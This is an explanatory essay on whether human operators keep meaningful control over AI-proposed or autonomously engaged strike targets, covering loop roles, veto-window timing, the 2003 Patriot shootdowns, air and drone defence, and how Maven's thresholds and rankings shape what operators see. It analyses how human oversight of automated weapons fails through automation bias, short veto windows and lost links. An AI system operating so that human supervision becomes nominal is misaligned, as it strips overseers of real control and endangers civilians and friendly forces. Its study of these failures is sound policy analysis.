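# Approving or supervising AI-chosen targets: whether the human operator keeps meaningful control

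## Human roles in a strike decision, and what counts as control

Armed forces use software to find, rank and propose targets, and some weapons attack targets that their own software has picked. Governments that field such systems usually say that a human still decides, but the human's job can differ greatly. One soldier watches a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself, and can step in to stop it. Another sits at a screen and approves or rejects strikes that a program proposes one after another. Whether the second soldier has more control than the first depends on how much of the strike was settled before the proposal reached the screen. Most people would guess that the second soldier does, since no strike happens without that soldier's consent.

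### How a strike comes about

Militaries call the process behind a strike the targeting cycle. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the cycle's six phases under NATO doctrine, drawing on the doctrine and on conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Political leaders first set objectives and approve broad sets of targets. In phase 1, the commander turns these into military tasks. In phase 2, target development, staff analyse a possible target, check the intelligence behind it, confirm that attacking it is lawful and serves the objectives, nominate it, and rank it on a list. In phase 3, staff match each target to a weapon or a non-lethal means. The commander then decides and assigns forces (phase 4), the forces carry out the attack (phase 5), and staff assess the result (phase 6). In practice, the phases overlap, and staff can return to earlier ones.

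Targets that turn up at short notice go through a shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Crews also follow it in the last stretch of a planned mission. In a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof follows an F-16 pilot through these steps on a mission to hit a military compound with a satellite-guided bomb, at night, in cloud and heavy rain. To "find" the compound, the pilot flies to coordinates that somebody else supplied. To "fix" a target means to identify it positively, but in this weather the pilot will not see it and relies on checks that staff made before take-off. The compound does not move, so there is little to track. Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already dealt with the legal questions of the "target" step. To engage, the pilot presses a release switch when the computer indicates the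 best moment. The damage assessment may be no more than a report that the bomb hit. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or weigh the law at any step.

The person who releases the weapon may decide rather little, and this was already so before anyone discussed artificial intelligence. Ekelhof concludes that control over a strike is spread across many people at many points in the targeting cycle, and suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. Militaries most want software for this work because they have more data than analysts can read.

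### In the loop, on the loop, and go/no-go

Engineers spoke of a "human in the loop" decades before soldiers did, to mean that a person forms an integral part of a control system. In the debate about weapons the loop is the cycle that leads to the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three groups:

- **In the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
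- **On the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch treats an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop if its supervision is too limited to count. It makes no similar exception for an in-the-loop weapon whose operator gives the command without thinking.

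These labels cover two kinds of technology. Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can pick out and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Sari (2026) finds that most other definitions centre on the same capacity. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the order to a human. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives an example from a US military demonstration in 2020. A ground station called TITAN gathered and enriched sensor data, a program called Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and a third system, FIRESTORM, paired those targets with weapons. Together they did much of phases 2 and 3 of the cycle. None of the three is a weapon, so the directive does not apply to them.

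People use "go/no-go" for many kinds of final check before an action, and it has no standard definition. Here it means a role in which the system proposes a target and the human can only approve or reject it. If the human does nothing, no strike follows. This is the narrowest role that still counts as being "in the loop", a label that also covers a commander who builds a target list from scratch, sends drones for a closer look, and chooses the weapon and the time of the strike. In the "on the loop" role, the system selects and engages targets by itself unless the human watching stops it.

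### Four questions, and one strike run twice

The labels indicate little more than who has to act before the weapon fires. Comparing two roles properly also requires knowing what happens if the human does nothing, what the human is allowed to do besides say yes or no, what the human can see, and how much time the human has.

In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a truck behind a warehouse at the edge of a town, and a recognition program classifies the truck's load as a rocket launcher. An armed drone is circling nearby.

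In the first run a supervisor is on the loop. The program sends the armed drone towards the truck, and the drone will fire in ninety seconds unless the supervisor intervenes. The supervisor has live video and can stop the attack, hold the armed drone in orbit, bring the surveillance drone round for another angle, take the street out of the search area, or give the armed drone a different task. After forty seconds, a minibus pulls up beside the warehouse. The supervisor holds the attack until the bus has gone, uses the time to look at the truck from the other side, sees that the load is drainage pipe, and calls the attack off.

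In the second run, the same program proposes the same truck as a target to a go/no-go operator. The screen shows a still image taken six minutes earlier, a set of coordinates, the words "rocket launcher", a confidence score of 87 percent and two buttons. No missile launches unless the operator approves. There is no countdown, but thirty more proposals are waiting and the operator's superiors want them cleared within the hour. The minibus arrived after the image was taken. The operator cannot ask for a new image, find out what the score is based on, or postpone the strike. The load in the image looks long and tubular. The operator approves, and the missile hits the truck, which is carrying pipe, while the minibus is next to it.

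If the supervisor is instead monitoring six drones and is looking at another one when the minibus arrives, the on-the-loop system fires. A go/no-go operator who is equally distracted approves nothing, so there is no strike and everyone at the warehouse lives. The main argument for ranking the go/no-go role higher is that inattention leads to a missed target rather than bystander deaths, and that a person has approved every strike.

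That advantage is real, but it concerns only the first of the four questions. A yes or no decides whether a proposed strike goes ahead. It does not determine what the system looks for, which weapon it uses, when it attacks, or whether anyone checks again. A supervisor who can redirect, pause or re-task the system can influence all of these. The safe default is also less secure than it looks, because it protects people only if an inattentive operator stays silent. If the operator habitually presses yes, strikes in effect go ahead by default, even though the software has not changed.

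The example above favors the supervisor. A designer could reverse the comparison by giving the supervisor four seconds and a single stop button. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, Leins doubts that real supervisors get a console as generous as the one imagined here. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Leins thinks that being on the loop will almost certainly not let a person pause, question and stop the machine as Petrov did. Even if Leins is right about how militaries build and staff such systems, the default can be safe while the answers to the other three questions are poor, or the reverse.

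### When control is meaningful

The go/no-go operator in the second run lacks what is usually called meaningful human control, which means having enough information, time and power over an attack to be its real author and not merely present when it happens. The phrase entered the diplomatic debate through Article 36, a British organisation that works against unacceptable weapons. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for delegates to the UN talks on conventional weapons, pointed out that having a person in or on the loop does not ensure such control. Its example was a person who "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on", with no other information. Article 36 (2016) later made this point one of the idea's two premises, stating that pressing the button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control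 in any substantive sense. The other premise is that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all.

The person with the light and the button fully meets the formal test of the go/no-go role, because nothing fires unless that person acts. The example therefore counts most against the arrangement that is considered safer under the loop labels.

It might seem to apply to Ekelhof's pilot too, who also presses a switch when a computer suggests it. Ekelhof thinks this is arguable either way, because the pilot hardly deliberates before pressing the switch but, if well briefed, does anticipate the effect of a known weapon on a known target. Ekelhof would rather ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. This seems right, and it makes the go/no-go role look worse. The pilot needs to decide little because analysts, lawyers and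 a commander have already examined the compound. If software has taken over most of that examination, the operator's approval may be the only human judgement about the target.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that having a human in the decision is necessary but not sufficient. The human must also have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable and responsible for the result. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, imagines a poorly trained person watching a list of designated targets stream across a screen, who has to verify each one and press a button to authorise the attack. If rushed or badly informed, this person "may be no better than an automaton". We tend to blame people less for decisions they make under those conditions. Asaro therefore assigns part of the blame to whoever designed the conditions, and calls it irresponsible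 to build a system that makes such decisions likely. Asaro's definition of an autonomous weapon system also closes the gap left by Human Rights Watch. It covers any automated system that can start lethal force without the "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" of a human. On a strict reading, this includes a go/no-go system whose operator merely presses the button.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, set out five levels of human control in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He took the scale from research on how people supervise machinery and gave a verdict on each level.

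| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
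| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

Level 3 is the go/no-go role, and level 4 is the on-the-loop role, at least when the operator has little time to veto. Sharkey ranks approval above a veto but rejects both. The objection to approval is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it. A short veto window makes that bias worse. Sharkey also argues that letting an attack go ahead unless somebody objects reverses the presumption in the laws of war that protects civilians.

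Sharkey's rejection of level 4 relies heavily on the shortage of time, which is part of how the level is worded. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use nearly the same scale but describe level 4 as a supervisor who can override the program's choices and abort the attack, without mentioning a time limit. They also want rules that set the level of control for each use of a weapon according to its task and surroundings, rather than one level for all uses. An unhurried supervisor over empty sea would then be judged separately from a supervisor with seconds to act over a town.

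Sharkey also lists five conditions for meaningful control, and the two roles compare differently under these than under the levels. The operator should know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, be actively engaged mentally, have time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. An operator who only gives a go/no-go decision cannot abort the attack after approving it and is not guaranteed to see what has changed. Supervisors on the loop can abort by definition, but they tend to lack time to deliberate and often are not actively engaged.

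### Whether to keep the loop at all

A human may be described accurately as "in the loop" or "on the loop" without having real control, which is perhaps a reason to drop those labels. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Defense Department should stop using them to assess AI and should adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting.

Whether a human counts as in the loop can depend on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering the car and switching the device on, but on the loop if it covers only the regulation of speed and distance. A British training card made with the defence ministry's science laboratory, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, makes the same point with an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the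 missile, so a human appears to be in the loop. The missile then searches with its own radar and steers itself to the target, and no human is in that loop.

DiNapoli's other main criticism is that the label "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for the person's involvement. It applies equally to someone who understands the inputs and can shape the outcome and to someone who isn't paying attention. DiNapoli borrows from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price a list of nine purposes a human in the loop may serve, including correcting errors, absorbing blame, slowing things down and preserving a job. The label covers all of these, so someone who is there only as a "warm body" is in the loop as much as someone who catches mistakes.

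The metaphor also draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from designers and testers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but US accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli objects to the metaphor itself because it defines people's position relative to the machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them.

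These criticisms are hard to answer, and the charge about quality seems to me the decisive one for the go/no-go role.

The missing threshold matters most for the go/no-go role, which is considered acceptable almost entirely because of the label. But DiNapoli's replacement definition also has a gap, because it doesn't require that a human be able to intervene. Under this proposal, control of a system is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". Three of the four earlier definitions DiNapoli compares (from Sharkey's committee, Article 36 and the ICRC) do require some means of intervening, but DiNapoli drops the requirement as too narrow and inconsistent with what states already do. In DiNapoli's view, human control can instead come from design and testing, from an operator's part in the system, or from oversight, and less of one requires more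 of another. For instance, DiNapoli accepts that a gun that shoots down incoming rockets in fully automatic mode can be under meaningful control, because engineers put their judgement into its code and tested it.

Letting prior testing make up for a lack of human control during operation may be tolerable for a gun that fires at rockets. For a system that selects people or buildings, it would allow a weapon that nobody can stop once it is running, provided it had been tested well enough. DiNapoli gives no measure of how much testing would make up for a given loss of human control. DiNapoli also reports that the ICRC is unsure that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets.

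Giving up the loop would also mean giving up a distinction that outsiders can check. The loop labels are crude, but they record whether a weapon can fire without a human act, which an inspector or a foreign government could in principle establish from the way it is built. Whether somebody "understands and shapes" its outcomes is a matter of degree, and the military that owns the weapon will always know most about it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) keeps the decision loop and tries to locate the points at which autonomy weakens it.

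Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons in general. For nuclear weapons, however, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. This phrase is open to objections about where the loop begins and ends. But a promise that humans would "understand and shape" the outcomes of a nuclear launch system would be weaker, because thorough testing before a crisis might be enough to keep it.

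## Supervising a weapon that fires unless stopped

Air defences are the on-the-loop weapons with the longest record. At least 89 militaries operate systems that track and shoot down aircraft, missiles or rockets, and many of these can fire without a new human command. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems and argue that decades of using them have quietly lowered the standard for what a human operator has to do.

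### From radar contact to interception

An engagement starts when a search radar picks up an object. A computer works out the object's speed and path and checks whether it is entering the zone the system protects. Some systems also send a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by rules people programmed in advance. In manual mode, an operator must then approve the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever fits its criteria, and the operator can only veto the attack in the time that remains.

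C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a fairly simple case, grew out of a 2004 request from the US Army's chief of staff for better protection for troops in Iraq. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, C-RAM links ground radars to a land version of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun. When the system detects an incoming round, it turns on strobe lights to send people to cover and authorises the gun to fire explosive bullets at the round. Raytheon, the gun's maker, advertises accurate prediction of where a round will land and a choice between man-in-the-loop and autonomous operation.

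Whether a C-RAM gun fires depends heavily on where the incoming projectile is predicted to land. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021), Randall McIntire, a retired brigadier general who had converted a battalion to C-RAM, recalled that in the early days he had to explain to commanders why a gun had ignored a projectile flying right over it. The projectile was going to land outside the area that the gun defended.

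People can stop C-RAM by leaving it in a mode that requires their consent, changing the defended area, or halting the gun before it fires. Nobody can recall the bullets once they are fired, although they self-destruct in flight. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even for Phalanx. Yet Bode and Watts describe an automatic mode in which Phalanx destroys incoming rockets by itself within set limits. Both statements can be true if "authorising release" includes switching the gun to automatic before any particular rocket is in the air.

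Patriot, a US Army missile system, has a much longer range and a harder task. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise the shot, and an automatic mode, where the operator can only veto it. Operators can also keep the launchers on standby or abort a missile in flight. But Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks automatic mode is close to all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the software.

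The history of that mode explains some of this. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. In the 1991 Gulf War, semi-automatic mode was too slow against Iraq's Scud missiles, and the Army left the war confident in automatic mode.

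### The veto window

How much a supervisor's power to stop such a weapon is worth depends on simple arithmetic. The veto window is the time left over once the supervisor has done everything that stopping the weapon requires:

veto window = time to firing − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose, for illustration, that a system alerts its supervisor 15 seconds before it fires. The supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to work out what the system is about to attack and whether that is a mistake, and 2 to reach the control and press it. That leaves 1 second to spare. If the second step takes 10 seconds instead of 8, the veto comes 1 second after the shot.

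An average window of 1 second is also unreliable, because response times vary. If the supervisor takes 14 seconds on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, they will be too late about 37 percent of the time. They would have no realistic chance of handling a second alert that arrived at the same moment, because understanding and acting on it would take another 10 seconds, bringing the total to 24.

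A longer-range radar, a clearer alarm or a better-placed switch would each give the supervisor more time to intervene. So would a weapon that operators can abort after launch, since the deadline then moves from firing to impact. Teaching operators to accept the system's classification is a tempting way to gain several seconds, but it cuts the time they spend understanding the situation and leaves them no reason to use the seconds gained.

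### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the earlier incident. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

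The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and lack of IFF response. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. Separate, unencrypted IFF codes might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic around them.

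The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the difference matters. With the illustrative 14 seconds from above, the crew could have stopped and looked again if they had a minute, but not if they had 10 seconds. The British board also found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so waiting a little longer might have been enough. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

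*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew.

Afterwards, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had units leave the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

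Central Command's summary gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as one. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made everyone more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. If Hawley is right, however, nobody decided to fire, and the measure meant to force a second look had turned an order to get ready into an order to shoot. Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

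It is also not entirely clear which role these crews had. The British inquiry describes a crew that launched a missile, which suggests a go/no-go decision. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says humans were "in the loop" both times. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Tornado shootdown is therefore weak evidence that a fire-unless-stopped default kills people, and stronger evidence that human control can fail under either default when operators have bad information and have been trained to trust the system.

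The downing of a Ukrainian airliner by an Iranian Tor-M1 battery in January 2020 supports the same conclusion. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused the two.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But the coalition also flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even an excellent classifier raises many false alarms. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly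 a third of its alarms would be wrong. The board found that the largely automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. It asked for more operator control, better IFF, more sharing of data between air defences, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Some of this happened. Right after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army later revised the software, tried out a larger command post so that decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. British reviewers recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. But when the Army tested the new software and command post in 2006, Hawley's team saw the same kinds of mistake far too often, including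 simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. In 2017 Hawley still found the training too short.

### Why supervisors notice late and take over late

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training, Michael Vane, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect to. Watching closely when nothing happens is tiring and stressful, and automation gives operators more indicators to watch and less to do. After a system has worked for months, they also come to see checking as a waste of time. As a result, they take longer to notice when something is wrong.

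Supervisors who leave aircraft tracking to software can take over late because they need more time to understand the situation. After the alarm, with limited time to act, they have to work out what each aircraft has been doing, which an operator tracking by hand would already know. Their skills also fade. According to a 2003 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened Patriot officers' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

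Better automation can make this worse. As the software handles more of the ordinary cases, the supervisor gets less practice and is left with the odd cases that the software could not handle. Hawley therefore rejects the idea that automation reduces the need for expertise. The Army had cut training and crew experience after 1991, and Bode and Watts note that a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision in the Tornado case. Simulators help, but crews cannot easily rehearse a situation that nobody has thought of. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the human control described in its manual.

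Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so his account partly vindicates him, though the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. The record is also biased toward failures, because a mistaken launch leaves wreckage and an inquiry, while a supervisor who spots a false track and stops the engagement leaves hardly any trace. We can't infer from two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties how many others the crews prevented. But the two shootdowns do show that the veto failed when the software, the training and the missing data all made a mistaken launch more likely.

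### When waiting for consent costs lives

Hawley does not oppose automatic air defence. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who must approve each interception will fall behind, and so will supervisors who trust the system too little to let it work. Suppose ten rockets will all get through unless the defence fires at them within 15 seconds. With the timings used earlier, an operator approving shots one at a time would approve the first after 14 seconds and be too late for the other nine. The operator could approve all ten with one press, but that is little different from switching on automatic mode.

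Holding fire until a human approves, the safe default in the go/no-go role, is unsafe against an incoming rocket. If the human does nothing, no interceptor launches and the rocket hits someone. The US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) says the Navy built its last-ditch guns to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. RTX, which makes the Phalanx gun, says in *Last line of defense* that a Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit the destroyer USS Gravely, with more than 300 sailors aboard.

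The Air Force's restriction after the F/A-18 shootdown shows how a consent step can weaken a defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get permission from another service, so in Hawley's words the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". CNAS calls the resulting loss of trust even more catastrophic than the shootdowns. That seems overstated, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept. The restriction therefore caused no deaths in that war, though it could easily have caused many in another.

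Both kinds of error occurred in Kuwait within about a day of each other in 2026. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Baldwin asking for the Army's investigation. On 2 March CENTCOM reported the friendly fire incident in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). There is no sign that a consent step let the drone through. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, an opinion piece, attributes the F-15 incident to allies being unable to see each other's radar tracks, and says the Kuwaiti operators followed their procedures. If so, an approval button would not have helped much, because the person pressing it would have had the same incomplete information.

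The other half of the defensive case is that some targets are easy to identify. A mortar shell follows a predictable arc, has nobody on board, and threatens the base only if it is about to land there. Shooting one by mistake wastes ammunition. This argument is strong for C-RAM, provided that people have kept friendly aircraft out of the way and considered where debris will fall. It is much weaker for Patriot, which has to tell missiles from aircraft with crews inside. The argument also depends on the target rather than the gun. Raytheon's list of targets for Phalanx includes mortar shells, jets, small boats and a swimmer, and the ease of identifying shells does not justify leaving the gun on automatic against a swimmer.

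### Drones and swarms

Defending against drones looks like a natural extension of C-RAM, and some American officers have wanted to automate more of it. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded North American air defence, told senators that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to keep up. A year later the official responsible for counter-drone requirements said that the rules still required a human in the loop for defence against small drones. DiNapoli reports both statements and also quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, who doubted in 2024 that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

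Drones are harder to sort than shells, though. They turn, loiter and fly slowly, and a defender may have plenty of its own in the same sky. As in 2003, the few hostile objects are then among many friendly ones. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* describes a possible solution in a fictional battle, where a tank's automated gun mount spots dozens of drones but holds fire because friendly positions lie in front of it. This restriction protects the friendly troops without the tank's commander having to react in time, but it works only if the gun has accurate information about where they are. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado did not have accurate information about where aircraft were.

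Neither part of the defensive argument applies to attack drones that search for their own targets. A truck parked behind a warehouse is not about to hit anyone in 15 seconds, and its path does not show whether it is military. Unless the commander has to keep up with an opponent's machines, the short deadline comes from the design of the attack, and the commander could lengthen it. Supervision is harder still when there are many drones. If each alert takes 10 seconds to understand and act on, one person can handle at most six a minute, and a swarm could easily produce more.

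The armies fighting in Ukraine have the most reason to try autonomous weapons. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko describe an "accelerating autonomous arms race" there in a 2026 collection from the Modern War Institute. But according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, people were still piloting the drones in Ukraine when the essay appeared because AI became unreliable when conditions differed from its training data. Humans had to keep so much control that the autonomy was more a hindrance than a help. Better models may remove that technical limit.

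Jamming is a harder problem for the supervisor. Militaries want autonomous drones largely because an enemy can cut the radio link to a pilot, but the supervisor needs the same link to receive video and veto a strike. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more generally that a human fail-safe is "structurally absent" in the conditions that make autonomy most necessary. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army monograph, accordingly places the human's role mainly before the mission, in certifying the weapon, authorising its use, restricting what it may do and holding operators accountable for the missions they authorise.

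A drone's designers must decide what it does when it loses its link to the supervisor. If it breaks off the attack, the supervisor keeps a real veto, but the enemy can defeat the drone by jamming the link. If it continues, it is no longer an on-the-loop weapon for the rest of the flight, and the launch was the last human decision about the strike.

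## How the software decides which targets the operator sees

A go/no-go operator does not have to act before a deadline to stop a strike, but can only approve or reject what appears on the screen. By then, software has usually narrowed a far larger number of possibilities to the option set, which is the targets and courses of action the operator sees.

The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises, but leaves out technical details because units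 are still using it. Public information covers the broad sequence of steps but few of the settings within it.

### From data feeds to a box on the screen

The software can propose an object as a target only if at least one of its data sources picked it up. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Commands can ask for more sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that Maven's developers had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

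Computer-vision models then search the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced many of these models. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, told The Cipher Brief that the object they are looking for fills about 0.02 percent of a picture taken from space. That is roughly a square centimetre on a small tabletop. Often, someone has also tried to hide the object. By comparison, a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the picture at an automated passport gate.

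The models mostly find what people have trained them to find. Whitworth said that the agency would train new ones for equipment and behaviours "that we want to prioritize", as ExecutiveGov (2025) reported, so people's priorities shape the options before the operator sees them. An essay in the Modern War Institute collection adds that algorithms can outdo people at searching masses of data, though not necessarily at accuracy, and that they help where a target has a definable signature. Tanks have such a signature, which is often missing for a man who may or may not be a fighter. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports, though, that Maven's models were badly adapted even to tanks, as well as to snow, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that engineers retrained them overnight.

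A vision model normally gives each detection a score, often between 0 and 1, for how well it fits a category such as "rocket launcher". The score can be read as the chance that the label is right only if somebody has checked, on similar images, that labels scored 0.87, for example, are correct about 87 percent of the time. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a detection becomes a proposal. Maven's thresholds are not public, but in any such system, lowering the threshold catches more real targets and also produces more false proposals.

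Suppose, for illustration, that an area contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,500 are military. Three possible thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Military vehicles proposed | Civilian vehicles proposed | Share of proposals that are right | Military vehicles left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 98% | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 600 |
| 0.50 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 57% | 200 |

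The middle setting wrongly flags only about one civilian vehicle in a thousand, but a tenth of its proposals are still wrong because harmless objects far outnumber targets, as they did for Patriot in 2003. No setting eliminates both false alarms and missed targets, and whoever chooses the setting decides how many civilian vehicles the operator will see as proposed targets.

In Project Maven's first field trial, in Somalia, the algorithms were "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using them. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, recounts this in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The labels also flickered because the software judged each video frame separately, so it could detect an object in one frame but not the next.

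If more detections pass the threshold than the operator can examine, the software must rank them. An operator who examines only the first 200 of 1,000 detections will never see the other 800, so the ranking matters as much as the threshold. Ranking by confidence favours targets that are easy to recognise, which are not always the most important or the farthest from civilians.

Maven also helps to pair a target with a weapon. According to CSIS, a recommendation algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets available for a strike, and the Pentagon's demonstrations compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS mentions that the map can show civilian populations, but not whether they affect the ranking. This could matter if, for example, a jet with a large bomb is four minutes away and a drone with a small missile is eleven minutes away. Ranking by time would put the jet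 first, but giving weight to the houses nearby might put the drone first.

A potential target appears on the screen in a yellow box. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, Stanley moves a detection into the targeting process with "left click, right click, left click". The user can then compare strike options, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Stanley has said elsewhere that this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

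Maven can give its users more than a go/no-go role by letting them switch data sources on and off, choose which algorithms to apply, check the labels and compare weapons. But Probasco notes that Maven can also restrict the data and shape the interface according to a user's role and clearance, so people at different points in the same strike can have very different options. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports a Palantir representative's example in which the platform sends the target directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

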